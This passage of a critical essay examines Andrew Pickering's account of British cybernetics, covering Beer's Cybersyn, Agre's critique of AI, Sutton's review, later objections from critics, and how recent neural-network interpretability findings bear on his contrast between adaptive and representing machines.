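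CHECO presents a different difficulty because it was a computer model of an economy, and Beer had named the economy as one of the systems nobody could ever fully know. Pickering grants the point, but replies that the programs at System Three discarded almost all the information that reached them, and that managers were to keep correcting the models against results.

This reply answers the charge that Beer had come to treat knowledge as a fixed store. It does less to distinguish him from other forecasters, because any competent forecaster compares predictions with results and revises the method. Cybersyn also left no record of full operation, so we can't judge how well the corrections would have worked. Pickering reports that much of Beer's consulting used the model as a diagnostic tool. Consultants compared an organisation with the diagram to find out what was wrong with the organisation,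 which means they used the diagram as a representation.

The cyberneticians' work ranges from the homeostat and the basic tortoise, which had no model of their surroundings, to Beer's scheme for Chile, which had a large one. The early machines show that people were building artificial brains on other principles before symbolic AI became dominant, and to that extent they support Pickering's claim that cybernetics was a distinct line of work. The evidence for two separate paradigms is weaker, because Beer's scheme in the early 1970s was designed for managers to consult computer models much as other planners did.

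### A book grown from a journal issue

*Mechanical Bodies, Computational Minds* began as the Spring 1995 issue of the *Stanford Humanities Review*, which Franchi and Güzeldere edited under the title "Constructions of the Mind". Sutton found that 12 of the book's 19 papers were reprinted from that issue almost unaltered. The additions included Pickering's essay and a 1997 debate from the online magazine *Slate* between the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett about the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov.

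Franchi and Güzeldere wanted AI researchers and humanities scholars to re-examine the basic assumptions of both fields. Their opening chapter is 134 pages long, a quarter of the book. As Sutton summarises it, they distinguish "AI", a narrow research programme of the later twentieth century, from "artificial intelligence", the whole history of human attempts to create intelligence. They hope dialogue between the two will bring the sciences and the humanities together.

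Pickering's subject suits this purpose. Old automata can show that the wish to make thinking things is older than AI, but an AI researcher can dismiss them as toys. The homeostat and the tortoises are harder to dismiss because their builders were scientific contemporaries of the first computer engineers, had theories about the brain, and made machines that worked. Franchi and Güzeldere placed the chapter fifth, close to the historical pieces at the front of the book and directly before Douglas Hofstadter's paper on how people recognise the letter A.

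"A Gallery of Monsters" fits the volume only if adaptation counts as a kind of intelligence. Ashby thought it did, since he meant the homeostat as a model of a brain that learns to cope. Someone who reserves the word "intelligence" for reasoning could accept everything Pickering reports about the machines and still deny that they belong in a history of intelligence.

### Agre's chapter

The editors took their programme from another contributor, Philip Agre, who had a doctorate in computer science from MIT and became a professor of information studies. His chapter, the second in the book, first appeared in the 1995 issue as *The Soul Gained and Lost*. According to Sutton, the editors passionately defend Agre's call to make AI a meeting place for disciplines that study how agents interact with their environments. Agre's survey *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency* (1995) describes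 "principled characterizations" of interaction between agents and their environments as the common concern of a new body of AI research.

Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, explains Agre's thesis that "AI is philosophy underneath". Agre meant that AI's ideas come from philosophy and that its research programmes try to make those ideas work. When a programme gets stuck, the cause is often a tension in the inherited philosophy, so the failure is a clue to where the philosophy went wrong. Researchers have to look outside purely technical work to interpret the failure, but what they learn can lead to new technical projects.

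Agre blamed the trouble mainly on the division between mind and body, which he traced through Augustine, Descartes and Alan Turing. He thought it survived in AI as a set of habits. Researchers assumed that perception builds a model of the world, the mind writes a plan, and the body carries it out. In his book *Computation and Human Experience*, he urged the field to turn from thought in the head to activity in the world.

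Agre's argument is close to Pickering's contrast between representing and performing, and both chapters argue against Descartes. But Agre called his book a work of AI and remained sympathetic to computer modelling as a way of learning about people, while Pickering looked outside the field for an alternative that others had already built.

They also have nearly opposite reasons for doubting that agents need detailed models. Agre and a colleague, Horswill, argued in a 1997 paper quoted by Masís that people do their difficult thinking against a familiar and generally reliable background. Someone making breakfast at home needs no map of the kitchen, because the cups are where they were yesterday. Pickering thinks models fall short because the world is unreliable, like the tap in the hotel shower. Each may be right about different situations, but their views imply different approaches to design.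 Agre and Horswill wanted a positive theory of the environment that explains why a given behaviour works there, whereas Beer hoped that a pond with enough variety would make such a theory unnecessary.

Masís criticises Agre for never escaping the modern picture of the human being as a machine. Pickering would hardly take the same charge as a criticism, given how much he likes the way cybernetics puts people and machines on the same level.

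### Sutton's review and the missing chapter

Sutton harshly criticises the book. The editors do not tell readers that most of the papers are ten years old, explain why they chose the rest, or mark a well-known 1985 paper by the philosopher Fred Dretske as a reprint. Sutton finds an important thesis in their opening chapter but calls the chapter sprawling, repetitive and badly organised, and sees nothing precise in the volume to support its largest claims about AI's failings. Sutton thinks well of several of the 1995 papers, including Agre's, but finds the remaining papers and the additions disappointing, except for those by Dretske, Evelyn Fox Keller and Pickering.

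Sutton, a severe reader, calls Pickering's paper "strong" in the review but does not discuss its argument, so the praise is not evidence for any particular step in it.

Sutton mentions Pickering's essay while complaining about the chapter printed just before it. That chapter carries the title of a paper by Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, called "Marrying the Premodern to the Postmodern". The paper is about computers and organisms in biology and cybernetics after the Second World War, and Sutton thought it would have gone well with Pickering's. But the text printed under the title is the last chapter of Keller's *Making Sense of Life* (2002), which deals with cellular automata and artificial life. The actual paper is in *Prefiguring Cyberculture*, a 2002 collection from the publisher of the 2005 volume.

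## Objections and revisions since 2010

Most of Pickering's critics have responded to *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a book published five years after the essay. Their objections apply to "A Gallery of Monsters" only where the essay and the book make the same claims.

### What the book added

Two of the main figures in Pickering's book, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, built no machines. In the 1950s Bateson connected schizophrenia with double binds, situations where a child and its parents can find no satisfactory way to go on. He compared them to homeostats stuck in oscillation. In the 1960s Laing and his colleagues set up a community at Kingsley Hall in London, where psychiatrists lived with their patients and tried to avoid using shock therapy and drugs. When patients would not talk, the psychiatrists tried whatever might reach them, including animal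 games of fighting and biting, and expected the experience to change psychiatrists as well as patients.

Pickering retells the story of Kingsley Hall in "Cybernetics in Britain", his chapter in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (Hui, 2024), where he likens the doctors and patients to homeostats searching together for a new balance. The comparison is loose, because a homeostat changes its settings when a current passes a fixed limit, and Pickering names nothing equivalent at Kingsley Hall.

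He also tried to explain why so little came of cybernetics, mainly by pointing to a lack of jobs. The cyberneticians worked outside any department, which gave them freedom but no posts to pass on. He told Davenport that the second generation found neither jobs nor obvious sources of funding. Even Ashby, whose career in Britain had run into difficulties by 1960, left for a professorship at the University of Illinois.

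Pickering's best evidence that the ideas were sound is the work of Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT in the 1980s. Brooks gave each robot several layers of simple behaviour, each running more or less directly from sensors to motors, with no central map or planner. Higher layers could override lower ones. He called this a subsumption architecture. Walter's tortoise had a crude version of it, in which the touch switch overrode light-seeking until the robot had cleared the obstacle.

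In the 2024 chapter, Pickering writes both that the tortoises "inspired" this kind of robotics and that Brooks "re-invented" it, which are different histories. If Brooks got the idea from Walter, he was continuing the tradition. But if he arrived at it separately, two engineers found the same solution forty years apart, which is better evidence for the solution than for the tradition.

### Military money and the word "control"

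Many people distrust cybernetics because Wiener's version began with anti-aircraft guns. Pickering calls this reasoning a "doctrine of original sin". *Cybernetics in Action* (Fazi, 2011), a review of the book, reports his two replies, that the British branch grew out of psychiatry and that in any case "sciences are not tainted forever by the moral circumstances of their birth".

The second reply is right, but the first leaves a good deal out. Jonathan Goodwin, a professor of English, notes in *Is the Network a Brain?* that the US Office of Naval Research funded Pask for fifteen years, citing an earlier review by Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics. Husbands and Holland (2012) report in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* that the government also put most of the British biologists to work on radar and communications during the war, where they learned electronics. Two members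 of the Ratio Club, the London dining club where British cyberneticians met from 1949, worked at a military research establishment, and a third was still employed by British intelligence.

Psychiatry was only one of several sources of British cybernetics, and the armed forces paid for some of the work Pickering likes best. He was more generous to the critics when he spoke to Davenport in 2021, saying he was not sure they were entirely wrong to see cybernetics as infatuated with technology. Wiener had refused military work after 1945 and warned about automation, but Pickering found it hard to think of anyone else who had.

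A related complaint is that cybernetics is a science of control, and so of policing. Pickering answers in the 2024 chapter that nobody can set the behaviour of an exceedingly complex system the way a thermostat sets the temperature of a room. He argues that control in British cybernetics therefore meant what Pask called "conversation", an exchange in which both sides change. This describes Musicolour well but the homeostat less well, since Ashby built the homeostat to hold a current within limits he had chosen.

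Mirowski also complained that Beer's thinking resembles that of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, whose name appears in neither the index nor the references of Pickering's book. Goodwin repeats this complaint, which is harder to answer. Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, so prices should coordinate them instead. Hui notes in the introduction to the 2024 collection that Hayek thought cybernetics gave the best description of how markets work.

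Beer and Hayek started from similar doubts about how much a central authority can know, but Beer went to work for Allende and Hayek defended free markets. Pickering told Davenport that the "rational and logical brain" is central to neoliberalism. Hayek is an awkward case for this claim, because he was one of neoliberalism's founders and built his case on the limits of what reason can know.

### Behaviourism and influence

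Goodwin's own objection is that early cybernetics was strongly influenced by behaviourism, which studied what animals do and how rewards and repeated pairings change it, but left out thoughts. The computational approaches that replaced early cybernetics grew out of an attack on behaviourism, and he finds it "peculiar" that the behaviourist offshoot inspired a counterculture devoted to freedom.

The cyberneticians did draw on behaviourism. Walter's learning circuit imitated Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, and Pask "trained" his iron threads by rewarding them with current. If Pickering meant only "behaviourist" by "performative", he would have rediscovered an approach that most psychologists had good reasons to abandon.

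The best reply is that the cyberneticians did two things behaviourists usually did not. First, they built the mechanism that produced the behaviour. Ashby could point to the relay that made the homeostat try again, while a strict behaviourist declined to speculate about what went on inside the rat. Second, Pask let the machine train the person. Musicolour's performers changed how they played when the machine stopped responding, whereas in a conditioning experiment the rat changes and the experimenter carries on as before. These differences justify a separate word, but they do not make the cyberneticians' idea of learning new.

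Goodwin also calls cybernetics a largely forgotten dead end in science, and says the British tradition had relatively little influence even on other cyberneticians. Beer's Viable System Model never caught on as a management fad. Pickering hardly disputes this. He began his 2025 talk by calling the field "a backwater", and he attributes the failure to the missing institutions.

Fazi partly agrees with Pickering. She wonders what people would be typing into today if Beer's biological computing had received the money that went into digital machines. The question is fair, though Beer's pond computer did not fail for lack of money. Fazi also points out that the study of bodies and their surroundings has become the "staple diet" of cognitive science, so some of the ideas have fared much better than the people who first held them. This supports Pickering's claim that the ideas were worth having,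 but it does little to support his picture of a neglected alternative, because researchers took up much the same ideas without leaving the mainstream.

### The American connection

Husbands and Holland agree with Pickering that British work was at first "largely independent" of American work, but it was much less so after 1949. The organiser of the Ratio Club timed its first meeting so that McCulloch, the American neurophysiologist, could give the opening talk. The talk disappointed the members, and Ashby wrote in his journal that they did not have much to learn from McCulloch. Over the next few years, McCulloch invited four members to the Macy conferences and hosted one in his Chicago laboratory for a year. He later supported Beer and Pask.

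Ashby's visit to the 1952 Macy meeting shows how much these contacts could matter. He gave two talks, one on the homeostat and one on whether a mechanical chess player could beat its designer, and the Americans attacked both. Julian Bigelow, Wiener's old collaborator, conceded that the homeostat might be "a beautiful replica of something", but could not see what it replicated. Walter Pitts asked what the random numbers were for, since any other list of settings would have worked as well. Ashby more or less agreed, saying he had used random ones to show that it could be done that way.

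Ashby's chess talk had relied on randomness to generate new moves, and there the objection was more fundamental. When looking for a card in a pack whose order is unknown, going through the pack from top to bottom works as well as drawing at random. It works better if each drawn card is put back, because random draws may then repeat a card. Ashby defended his position at the meeting, but afterwards he worked through the criticisms in his journal and concluded that his emphasis on randomness had been "misplaced". The paper was already in press, and when it appeared a fellow member of the Ratio Club published the same objection.

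American critics changed Ashby's mind about his use of a random table, which makes the homeostat look so unlike an ordinary machine. The table was a convenience, and the important part of his design was the test for distinguishing good settings from bad ones.

Pickering can reply that people may be friends, and even correct each other, while working on different things. In the 2024 chapter he bases the distinction on the homeostat, because British cyberneticians kept returning to the idea of two systems that adjust to each other until both settle. This is a better criterion than nationality or an interest in the brain, which McCulloch shared. But it leaves out much of what British cyberneticians did. The Ratio Club had 21 members, including Alan Turing, and only two of them, Ashby and Walter, are among the six main figures of Pickering's book.

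### Did the cyberneticians want models too?

The club nearly took its name from Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who died in 1945, at 31. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he argued that the mind is a kind of machine that builds representations, or small-scale models of reality, and uses them to anticipate events. His British colleagues revered him, and McCulloch considered his book one of the foundations of cybernetics. When Walter met Wiener and McCulloch's circle in 1946, he reported that they thought much as Craik had, "but with much less sparkle and humour".

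Conant and Ashby's theorem about good regulators and Beer's computer model of the Chilean economy also help make a strong case that cyberneticians, like other scientists, wanted an overview of the systems they dealt with so that they could act on them successfully.

Pickering (2025), an essay on the environment in *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, comes closest to an answer. The Glen Canyon Dam, finished in 1963, cut off most of the sediment that the Colorado River had carried downstream, and the sandbanks below it began to wash away. In 1983 an emergency forced engineers to release a great deal of water, and the flood rebuilt some of the banks. The dam's operators later began to stage floods, measure the results and adjust the next one. They use computer models, but Pickering says they treat the models as "revisable guides to seeing in the dark". He adds that Beer, who spoke of plans and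 models as "continuously aborting", had the same attitude.

The example partly supports Pickering. Nobody has calculated a permanent solution, and the banks still erode between floods. But the programme worked best once the operators timed its floods for periods when two tributaries, the Paria and the Little Colorado, were bringing down extra sediment. They could do that only because they knew where the sediment came from. Pickering calls science "ancillary, at most" to this way of working, but it seems more important than that here. His book *Acting with the World* (2025) extends the argument to farming, wildfire and Amazonian shamanism, among other cases.

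### "I made up my own story"

In his 2025 talk to the Cybernetics Society at Loughborough, Pickering accepted the charge that his account was selective. He now called his search for a common essence in the cyberneticians' writings a "mad project", because cybernetics has no more of an essence than physics does. The story he made up instead covered only some of their work and left out much by other people usually counted as cyberneticians.

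This is a large concession, but it also protects Pickering from historians who cite Craik or the Ratio Club's information theorists against him, because his account never included them.

Pickering still defends the story on three grounds. He thinks that it goes deeper than any of the writings he took it from, that it links all the projects that fascinate him into "a single unitary paradigm", and that other people can use it to invent new projects. The third ground is the strongest, because others can test it by trying to invent such projects. The second is close to circular, because the projects attracted him by resembling his own theory.

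The concession also affects the other half of his contrast, because if physics has no essence, then its knowable world is a story too. Both paradigms are then Pickering's own constructions, though they may still be useful. A manager who assumes that her firm will surprise her will probably run it differently from one who does not, whatever Ashby believed.

Pickering spent most of the talk complaining about what cybernetics has become. He thinks the field has narrowed to management, governance and conversation, and has lost both the machines that once drew crowds and any interest in Buddhists, roboticists or philosophers who might be allies. He wants conferences, art shows and even new universities to bring them together, but admits he does not know how to make this happen. He tried it in a small way, and it worked well before it "fizzled out".

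### Today's neural networks

Pickering contrasted machines that adapt with machines that represent, but current AI does both. Training adjusts a neural network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors, and nobody writes the facts in. Ashby would have recognised this, although his machine chose its settings without any such direction and stayed ready to change them again, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Researchers also find states inside these networks that stand for things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A fact is usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it. In Part 2, they used selected neurons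 to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, so what the neurons represent affects what the model does. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that picks out the intermediate steps a model uses in its reasoning, which are representations in the ordinary sense.

Pickering has discussed neural networks only briefly, and neither his 2024 chapter nor his 2025 talk and essay discuss this kind of research. In 2021 he told Davenport that networks basically do pattern recognition, which he thinks is a poor model of human knowledge because people do not walk around pointing at things and saying "cat" and "dog". That description no longer fits models whose reasoning has readable intermediate steps. In the 2024 chapter he puts "the neural nets of today" in the same tradition as the symbolic programs of the 1950s, because both treat the brain as an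 organ of representation. The new findings suggest he was right that the networks contain representations. They also make it harder to separate that tradition from cybernetics, because the networks acquired their representations by adjustment, which is how the cyberneticians hoped a machine would learn to cope without representations.
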